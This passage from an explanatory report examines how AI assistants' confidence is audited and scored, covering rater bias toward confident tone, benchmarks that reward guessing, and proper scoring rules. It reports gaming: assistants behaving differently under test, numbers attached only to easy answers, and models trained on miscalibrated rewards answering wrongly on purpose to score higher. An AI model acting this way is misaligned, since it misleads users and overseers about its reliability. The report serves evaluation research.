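- The auditor can examine the forecasting method as well as its record. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind, which uses the forecasts that the method would have made if events had gone differently. In a related test, an ignorant forecaster eventually fails, but this can take an extremely long time.
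- The test can demand hard computation. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which is probably impractical.
- The auditor can restrict what kinds of events are possible. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test that works when the order of events doesn't matter, but the auditor has to know that this is true.
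- The auditor can compare several forecasters, for example by checking whether one forecaster's "80%" is still right 80% of the time when another says 50%. This works best if at least one of them is well informed, since some comparative tests can be passed by forecasters who all know nothing.

AI models suit the first of these approaches better than human experts do. An auditor can freeze a copy of a model and run it on thousands of questions that no user has asked. If the auditor collects all the answers before revealing any outcomes, the model can't adjust its numbers to its record. The model could still give the same percentage every time, so the auditor should also measure discrimination.

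### When the test differs from everyday use

An assistant may also pass an audit because it behaves differently when tested. Audit questions often ask for a percentage and offer multiple-choice answers, while users ask in their own words. Sampling real conversations is the best remedy, but it raises privacy problems, and the mix of questions changes over time (tax questions may peak in January, for example).

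Corrections fitted to one kind of question may not work for another. Fedorova and colleagues found that their predictors worked best on the question sets used to fit them. Dey and colleagues adapted corrections to new questions without knowing the right answers. They used a probe (a small model that reads internal activity) to estimate which answers were right. In six tests, this lowered squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with a standard correction fitted to the old questions. In a separate test on harder maths problems, the method helped one model overall but made its confidence less accurate on pre-algebra.

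### Recalibrating on the audited questions

A developer who knows the audit questions can adjust the confidence figures to match the correct answers. Shabat and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible predictor can have no calibration error on one sample and a very large error elsewhere. The remedy is to freeze the model and any correction to its confidence figures, then audit them on new questions. Variants of the same question should all be either available to the developer or reserved for the audit, since a developer who has seen one version has partly seen the others. The drawback is that somebody has to check whether a new set of claims is true for every audit.

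New questions don't help if the developer can repeat the audit and publish only the best result. An assistant with a 30% chance of passing a single audit has about an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits. Registering every audit in advance would expose this selective reporting, but only if the developer can't run the audits privately first.

### Updates that void the record

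A good record for one version of a model may not apply to the next. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that further training raised models' confidence without a matching gain in accuracy in languages with little training data, even when the new training material didn't include those languages. A developer who checked only the languages in the update would have missed the change.

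A substantial update should therefore trigger a new audit. As a quicker first check, the auditor can rerun old questions with known answers and see whether the confidence figures have changed. This check is less reliable if the old questions are in the new model's training data, because the model may do better on them than on new questions.

### Choosing which answers carry a number

An assistant can also look calibrated by giving numbers only for easy questions. Suppose it answers 700 easy questions, marks each answer "95% sure" and gets 95% of them right. It also answers 300 hard questions without giving a number and gets half of them wrong. The stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but 150 of the 185 wrong answers have no number to warn the user.

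Auditors could expose this by reporting, next to the calibration result, how many answers had no confidence number and how accurate those answers were. Testing whether users take a missing number as a sign of certainty would require an experiment with users.

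## Why do raters and benchmarks reward a confident tone?

An assistant can pick up too confident a tone during ordinary development, even if its developer isn't trying to fool an auditor. The people who compare its answers often prefer the one that sounds surer, and many tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### How people judge confident advisers

The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers, who had each estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise (Wake Forest University, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*, 2001). Both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, but one gave more extreme probabilities. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire that one.

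In three experiments, published in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone found that students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right.

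The Brier score would be better for the less confident adviser. If both advisers are right on 70% of the stocks, one who always says 70% scores 0.21, while one who always says 95% scores 0.27 (lower is better).

Overconfidence can backfire once people see the mistakes. The Psychologist, a British magazine, recounts a 2007 experiment about two witnesses to a car accident. People believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about something else that day, and then they found the unconfident witness more credible. In two follow-up experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, found that credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed.

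People who rate AI answers may never see the mistakes, so it matters how people judge advice without feedback on its accuracy. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested this with 377 people, mostly students, who estimated strangers' weights from photographs. An adviser then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. Some advisers were right about all five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants could then revise their estimates, and accurate estimates earned tickets for a prize draw.

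One group found out for free how accurate the advice had been, a second never found out, and a third could spend one ticket per photograph to find out. The table shows how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
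| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When people got free feedback, they mainly followed the advisers who had been right, and the gap between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, they followed the confident advisers, whether right or wrong.

Confidence also made people less likely to check. Of those who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once when the adviser was unconfident, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. A confident adviser's mistakes are therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

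Later research suggests that the way an adviser expresses confidence also matters. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) compared people who stated their confidence in words with people who showed it through their manner, such as tone of voice or posture. Both kinds of confidence made a good first impression. Once participants learned how badly the person had performed, they thought less of those who had stated their confidence, but still preferred a confident manner to a cautious one. That preference did not hold when the manner was clearly tied to a specific claim that could turn out to be false. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since a confident manner can't be translated into a specific percentage.

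Fluent, unhedged prose may help an assistant in the way that confident posture helps a person. An assistant that wrongly answers "31 January" without a percentage has not said how sure it was, whereas adding "95% sure" would give the user something to hold against it. A developer who worries only about reputation might therefore prefer unhedged prose to a stated percentage.

Telling raters that a model tends to be overconfident might not be enough for them to correct for it. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. Participants adjusted to each adviser but didn't consistently apply what they knew about it to individual decisions, even when the researchers described its accuracy and confidence to them. They also gave too much weight to their own judgements, so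 the experiments don't show that people simply defer to machines.

Some people seem less susceptible to the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was very certain.

### Do people dislike uncertainty or just "I'm not sure"?

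People may not object to every expression of doubt. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events such as baseball games. Participants rated advisers who said "I am not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they didn't rate advisers lower for giving a percentage, a range or a statement that one outcome was "more likely". Given a choice between two advisers, most chose the one whose advice included the uncertainty. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), the one exception was "probably", which people disliked even from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident.

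An assistant might therefore be able to express doubt as a number without losing favour. However, someone who gives "a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" is forecasting a game that nobody could predict with certainty, while someone who says "I'm 57% sure the deadline is 31 January" is admitting that they don't know something others do. Listeners could reasonably think less of an adviser for not knowing the deadline, and these studies of sports forecasts don't test whether they do.

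### How raters' preferences get into a model

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model whose score for each answer predicts how much raters would like it. The assistant then answers new requests, and training adjusts it to produce answers with higher scores. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

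Training can turn a mild preference into a near-universal habit. Suppose two answers differ only in tone and raters choose the confident one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the best possible result multiplies the assistant's original odds of using the confident wording by

1.5^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how strongly the assistant has to stay close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that began by using both wordings equally often would end up using the confident one about 98% of the time. Real training is messier than this, but the example shows why a small bias among raters can have a large effect.

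Early studies found the bias at each stage of the process:

- Raters: *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared answers with varying degrees of assertiveness. Raters preferred the assertive ones, and tone also influenced their judgements of whether an answer contained errors. There was preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.
- Preference data: *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human choices that developers use for training.
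- Reward models: *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same response with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model tested tended to prefer the high score. Models trained with RLHF also stated too much confidence across five sets of questions.

The reward-model result suggests that stating confidence as a number may not avoid the penalty for "I'm not sure". If a reward model scores the same answer higher with "95%" than with "60%", training on those scores leads the assistant to inflate its percentages.

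*One Bias After Another* (March 2026) found that the bias was still present. The researchers added expressions of uncertainty to some answers and checked which answers reward models preferred. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the direct one to the hedged one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The bias can therefore make a reward model choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one.

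There is much stronger evidence that preference training encourages a confident tone than that it is the main reason a particular commercial assistant sounds too sure. The second claim remains unproven because developers can correct the scores or add other training, and they seldom publish the reward models behind their leading products.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

The second pressure would exist even if raters had no bias. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for an abstention. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

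*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know" scores 0, so any guess with a chance above zero has a higher expected score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep stating falsehoods with confidence partly because ordinary tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed on 365 such questions would get one right and 364 wrong on average. It would still score one point higher on an ordinary test than a model that admitted it didn't know.

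The incentive to guess remains when a model can answer most of the questions. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others right. The model that abstains on the other 30 scores 70 with no mistakes, while the one that guesses scores 76 on average, with 24 mistakes. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks the guessing model higher.

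Right-or-wrong grading rewards giving an answer but doesn't directly reward a confident tone. On a multiple-choice test, "B, but I'm only 30% sure" usually gets the same mark as "B", so stating an honest confidence level doesn't improve the score. If raters then prefer the plain "B", the two pressures together favour guesses stated without any sign of doubt.

Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses themselves to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Little-known people's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned a date can't work it out from others. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the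 model would then score lower on most tests.

### What the major benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that they chose from popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

| Task | Benchmarks | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and reasoning problems | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | The right option or exact answer | None |
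| Competition maths | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| Expert questions in many fields | Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| Following instructions | IFEval | Meeting the stated requirements | None |
| Fixing software | SWE-bench | Code that passes the tests | None |
| Real users' requests | WildBench | A mark out of 10 from a language model | Partial |

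WildBench may also encourage guessing. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore get a lower mark than a partly invented answer. This is an inference from the marking guide, not a measurement of how the marker treats such replies.

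The survey is small, but its benchmarks mattered to developers. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI had published results for several of them. HELM, one of the survey's sources, contains hundreds of evaluations, including some where "I don't know" can be the right answer. In one, the model is asked who probably planted a bomb but is told only the suspects' religions. Such tests get less attention than the main leaderboard.

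A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much an accuracy figure can hide. Two of the company's models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But when it gave an answer, it was right only about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Deducting as little as 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse their ranking. OpenAI chose an example that favors its newer model, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

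### Is the scoring really to blame?

The proof about guessing shows which strategy scores best on a test, but not that developers train models to follow it. OpenAI's own example is a partial counterexample, since the company released a model that abstained on half the questions and scored slightly lower as a result. Companies may also lose customers if their models give too many false answers. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore gives developers an incentive to train models to guess, but they can resist it if they accept somewhat lower rankings.

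The link is more direct when developers use the same scoring in training. If a developer rewards a model only for right answers, training favours guessing over abstaining, regardless of leaderboard results. To address this, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes training models to reason about their uncertainty.

Another objection is that separate tests for hallucination already exist. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, so the main benchmarks have to change. They cite a Stanford report, which observed that AI researchers have not widely adopted hallucination benchmarks.

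Searching the web reduces assistants' errors, but the incentive to guess remains when a search finds no clear answer. Models don't have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no factual errors, but few people would want to use it.

The best defence of right-or-wrong grading is that a test of ability should show what a model can do at its best. That is reasonable for software, where users can often run the code to check it, so a failed attempt may be little worse than none. It is much less reasonable for tax deadlines or drug doses, where users can't easily spot a wrong answer. A benchmark could serve both purposes if its instructions specified when a guess is welcome, but this requires a different scoring formula.

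### Which tests now count errors?

Some tests separate wrong answers from abstentions. The benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* does this by labeling unanswered questions "not attempted", and it can also measure calibration. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error beside its accuracy score, although accuracy remains the main result. AA-Omniscience, the factual test in Anthropic's 2026 system card, goes further by subtracting wrong answers from right ones.

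Counting errors can greatly change how models compare. Live in the Future, a website, lists AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5.5 was right on 57% of all questions, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% and declined only about 6%. (The website divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gave about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one. But the percentages have different denominators, and the true ratio is about 0.65.)

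These changes mostly concern tests of factual knowledge. The problem was still current in May 2026, when *Nature* published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Why rewarding hedges would be no improvement

Giving extra credit for expressions of doubt creates the opposite problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a grader adds 0.2 points whenever an answer contains a hedge. Hedged answers then score 1.2 if right and 0.2 if wrong. Hedging increases the score however likely the answer is to be right, so the best strategy is to hedge everything.

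When an assistant hedges every answer, users can't tell from the hedges which answers to check, just as they couldn't if every answer had the same percentage. Most will probably stop checking, or stop reading the hedges.

Indiscriminate hedging can look like an improvement in an experiment if the AI is often wrong, as the AI was when Kim and colleagues added hedges at random to its answers to medical questions.

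Rewarding abstention by itself has the same flaw, because a model that always says "I don't know" never makes a factual error. Low percentages aren't a safe target either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of zero. The user still gets only false answers and may ignore the warnings.

*One Bias After Another* tested a correction that reduced reward models' bias against hedges. The corrected models were better at choosing right answers that contained a hedge, but they also came to prefer uncertainty to directness in general. The paper reports that this preference varied with the reward model's actual uncertainty, which is more useful than a fixed bonus for hedging. An assistant trained on such scores could still learn to hedge too often, so its developer would need to check whether its hedged answers are wrong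 more often than its unhedged ones.

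## How can an evaluation reward honest confidence?

An evaluation can reward honest confidence with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under such a rule, forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The score depends on both the stated confidence and the outcome, unlike a fixed bonus for hedging.

### Why honesty gets the best Brier score

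Suppose a forecaster thinks "31 January" has a 70% chance of being right and reports a confidence of *q*. The squared difference will be (1 − *q*)² with probability 0.7 and *q*² with probability 0.3, so the expected score is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*² = 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

The 0.21 reflects uncertainty about the date, and no choice of *q* can reduce it. The other term is zero only when *q* is 0.7. The same algebra works for any belief *p*, with *p*(1 − *p*) in place of 0.21.

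The score has to square the difference between confidence and outcome, because with the plain difference a forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain. The table shows expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the probability is 70%, including penalties under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule.

| Reported confidence | Brier score | Plain difference | Logarithmic score |
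|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The logarithmic penalty is −ln(*q*) for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, while the Brier penalties are 0.81, 0.98 and nearly 1. This is an advantage for questions about drug doses, where the difference between 99% and 99.9% can matter. But a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average penalty infinite. Lay people often say they are 100% sure, so the Brier score is more practical when they supply the estimates.

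### Answering only above a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that could fit into existing right-or-wrong tests. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. An error therefore costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip.) An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

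*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is above the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average and should abstain. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.2 points and should answer.

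Exams such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT have deducted points for wrong answers in a similar way. The proposal differs from most earlier AI tests with penalties because the instructions state the penalty. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call tests that do this "open rubric" evaluations. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that answers most questions and one that often declines might both be using reasonable strategies for different penalties, and their ranking would depend on a penalty that neither was given.

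The rule measures whether a model answers and abstains at the right times. It works for assistants that never mention a percentage, but it treats 76% and 99% confidence alike when the threshold is 75%. It also ignores how wrong an answer is, so a date that is off by one day gets the same penalty as one that is off by nine months. Hedged answers don't fit its three categories, and a long biography with one false claim would count as an error.

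Using many thresholds recovers the missing detail. Suppose the points are multiplied by 1 − *t*, so that a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. A model that is 70% confident should answer at every threshold below 70%. Its points over all those thresholds add up to 0.7 − 0.7²/2 = 0.455 if the answer is right and −0.7²/2 = −0.245 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives 0.91 and −0.49, which is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general. The Brier score therefore covers every level of stakes at once, instead of only the one covered by a threshold test.

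Getting a model to follow the rule has been difficult. In earlier research, a model trained with many different thresholds behaved almost the same at all of them. He and colleagues traced this to a common training method that compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose half the group abstains and half answers wrongly. Abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −3 at a threshold of 75% or −9 at 90%. After the adjustment, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1 at both thresholds, so the larger penalty has no extra effect.

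He and colleagues removed the division and shrank the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. A small Qwen model then abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 10% and 49% at a threshold of 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so it clearly responded to the instructions but still fell short of 90%.

### Scoring the answer together with the confidence

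The Brier score alone can rate a useless answer above an honest attempt. An assistant that replies "31 February, 0% sure" gets a perfect score, because the answer is certainly wrong and the confidence is exactly right. An honest "31 January, 70% sure" has an expected penalty of 0.21. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that a model trained on the Brier score alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

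Their remedy, by Mehul Damani and colleagues, adds a point for being right:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An honest report scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so the 70% answer scores 0.49, a 30% answer scores 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one scores 0. The best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance of being right.

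The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The table compares training with the joint reward to ordinary training, which rewards only right answers.

| Test questions | Measure | Ordinary training | Joint reward |
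|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of six other sets | Right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | ECE | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The joint reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. It also improved calibration more than instructions to think about uncertainty did. The ordinarily trained model had an expected calibration error of 0.34 even with those instructions, while the jointly trained model had an error of 0.09 without them.

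On one of the six other sets, common-sense questions that every model got about 90% right, the ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated because it gave 85–100% confidence on every answer. An evaluation with only easy questions would have missed its overconfidence.

If the penalty is too large relative to the reward for a correct answer, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. When the Brier penalty counts double, an honest report earns *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), or *p*(2*p* − 1), on average. This is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. With a logarithmic penalty instead, not doubled, the same is true whenever *p* is below about 65%.

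*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploit this. The table shows a small Qwen model's accuracy after training with each reward on questions with missing evidence.

| Training reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Joint, Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
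| Joint, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Joint, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Relative losses in accuracy were largest on hard questions, where a model gains most by giving up. On one set of maths problems, the double Brier and logarithmic penalties reduced accuracy to almost zero, but on another the double Brier penalty did little harm. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports a version of the logarithmic penalty that preserved most of the accuracy. A faulty reward can therefore look safe on one dataset and fail on another, so evaluators should publish accuracy on hard questions separately.

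### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

ConfTuner trains the confidence number more directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the fact that a model assigns a probability to every number it could write next. Their formula, the tokenized Brier score, averages the Brier penalty over all those numbers:

loss = Σ (probability of writing *i*%) × (outcome − *i*/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong and the model had a 60% chance of writing "90%" and a 40% chance of writing "20%". The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.502. Training reduces this loss by making the model more likely to write lower numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number nearest to its true chance of being right. The method requires only a record of whether each answer was right, not a "correct" confidence figure for the model to copy.

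Li and colleagues trained their models on one dataset, HotpotQA, and tested them on four others. The table shows the ECE before and after training for two of the models.

| Test questions | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (same kind as in training) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| School maths | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
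| Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Llama improved greatly on trivia, but neither model improved much on questions with unstated steps. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on. A developer who tested only Llama on trivia would think the method worked much better than it did overall.

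He et al. had a similar problem with obscure facts. Their larger model, trained on maths and HotpotQA, answered about 8% of the questions correctly in a version of SimpleQA. Across thresholds from 0 to 90%, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 37 percentage points. A model that was always wrong would have fallen short by 45 points, and ordinary training did about as badly.

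One obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces during training, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that nearly always gives "95%" has little chance to learn when "40%" would score better.

Some progress extends beyond question answering to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents' stated confidence on whether they eventually succeeded. In one environment, TextWorld, their confidence after training predicted success with an AUROC of 0.722. The results depended heavily on the algorithm, and one version never learned to write its answers in a readable format.

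If right and wrong answers get similar confidence, even a perfectly calibrated assistant can't withhold most of its wrong answers without also withholding many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a nearly calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions, with overlapping confidence scores for its right and wrong answers. With the simulated score distributions, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions would also cut right answers from 75% to about 35%. An evaluation should therefore report how many right answers an assistant withheld to avoid errors.

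### Scoring what readers take from the reply

All of these methods score the model's own number or its decision to answer. In ordinary chat there may be no number, and readers also judge an answer by its length and tone. An evaluation can cover all of this by asking people to read the whole reply and estimate the chance that the answer is right, then scoring their estimates against the truth.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Readers who estimate 70% have an expected Brier score of 0.21. If a polished reply leads them to estimate 95%, their expected score worsens to 0.27, so a persuasive tone counts against the assistant.

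*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) develops an early version of this idea. A model writes a paragraph about a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The paper defines the model as well calibrated if the reader's forecasts are.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. They first generated many paragraphs on each topic, had another model merge them into one with statements of confidence based on how often each claim appeared, and trained Llama to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, Llama wrote paragraphs for a simulated reader and was trained on a logarithmic score of the reader's forecasts.

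Human readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with this model than with one trained only to be factual, and about as accurate or better. In tests with simulated readers, the benefit carried over to science and biomedical questions, and to biographies, a task the model wasn't trained on. For example, its biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne stated 75% confidence in one claim about his career and 50% in another.

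The result depends on the reader. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which helps isolate the effect of the text but is unlike normal life. A model could also learn phrases that improve a simulated reader's forecasts but confuse people. Simulated readers are practical for training, but an evaluation for lay users needs final scores from lay people.

A model can also improve its score by being vague. Band and colleagues noticed that their model's biographies were more accurate partly because it made less precise claims. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, describes a system that makes claims less precise on purpose. When it is unsure which American city is largest, it can replace "Los Angeles" with "a coastal city". A small model using the method was more factual than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions because its answers were less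 specific. Less specific answers can be helpful, but someone about to file a tax return needs a more precise answer than "the deadline is in winter". The marking rules therefore have to specify how precise an answer must be.

### Keeping the answer fixed while the tone changes

Reader-based scoring can still reward style. Suppose an assistant is right on 85% of the test questions, but readers estimate a 70% chance that each answer is right. A more authoritative tone that raises every estimate to 85% would improve the Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225, although readers would be no better at spotting the wrong answers. If the assistant were right on only half of a harder set of questions, the same increase would worsen the score by 0.0825.

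A control can expose this. For each of a few dozen replies, the evaluators keep the answer and the stated confidence fixed and rewrite everything else. "31 January, 70% sure" could appear in these forms:

- a plain sentence;
- a brisk, authoritative reply;
- an apologetic reply;
- a reply with two paragraphs of background that give no further evidence for the date.

Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should confirm that the versions contain the same answer, confidence and evidence. Each reader then sees one version, chosen at random. Any difference in the average estimates comes from style. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise readers' confidence, which suggests that there will often be a difference.

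If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, evaluators need about 400 readings of each style to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two styles. They could get these by writing forty replies in four styles each and having ten people read every version.

The same control helps explain why a new model beats an old one. The evaluators can rewrite both models' replies in the same plain style, again keeping the answers and stated confidence, and collect new estimates. If the new model's lead disappears, it came from style. Otherwise, the new model has given readers better answers or better information about which answers to doubt.

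### A worked design for lay users

The following design combines these pieces in a test of one assistant.

The evaluators write 400 questions that lay users might ask about tax, health, consumer rights, travel and household problems. The set needs easy and hard questions in every subject, plus about 40 that nobody could answer from the information given, such as "Will my refund arrive before Friday?" ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote their questions by hand and kept them private, and both precautions make sense here. Two experts agree on each answer, the date it applies to and the precision required. For the tax question, only the exact day counts as right, and any definite answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong.

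The assistant gets each question in an ordinary chat, worded as a user might type it, with no mention of confidence. Then, in a new chat, it gets the same question with a request for its best answer and its confidence as a percentage. Using separate chats prevents the request for a number from changing the ordinary reply. Running everything three times shows how much the results vary by chance.

A smaller run adds the threshold instructions at 50% and 90%. An assistant that responds to the stakes should abstain more often at 90% than at 50%, and the answers it still gives should be more accurate.

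Markers judge every answer without seeing the confidence, and refusals stay in the results. In the runs with percentages, the main score comes from the joint formula, and a refusal scores 0. An answer with an honest confidence of *p* earns *p*² on average, so refusing never scores higher on average than giving a best guess with an honest percentage.

The evaluators choose one run at random and prepare three versions of each reply: the ordinary chat reply, the reply with a percentage, and the bare answer with every sign of confidence removed. That makes 1,200 texts. If 1,200 lay people each read 20 texts, all on different questions, each text gets 20 readers.

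Half of those readers estimate the chance that the answer is right. The evaluators pay them according to the Brier score and explain that an honest estimate earns the most on average. The other half make a decision instead, because asking for an estimate might make people think harder than they normally would.

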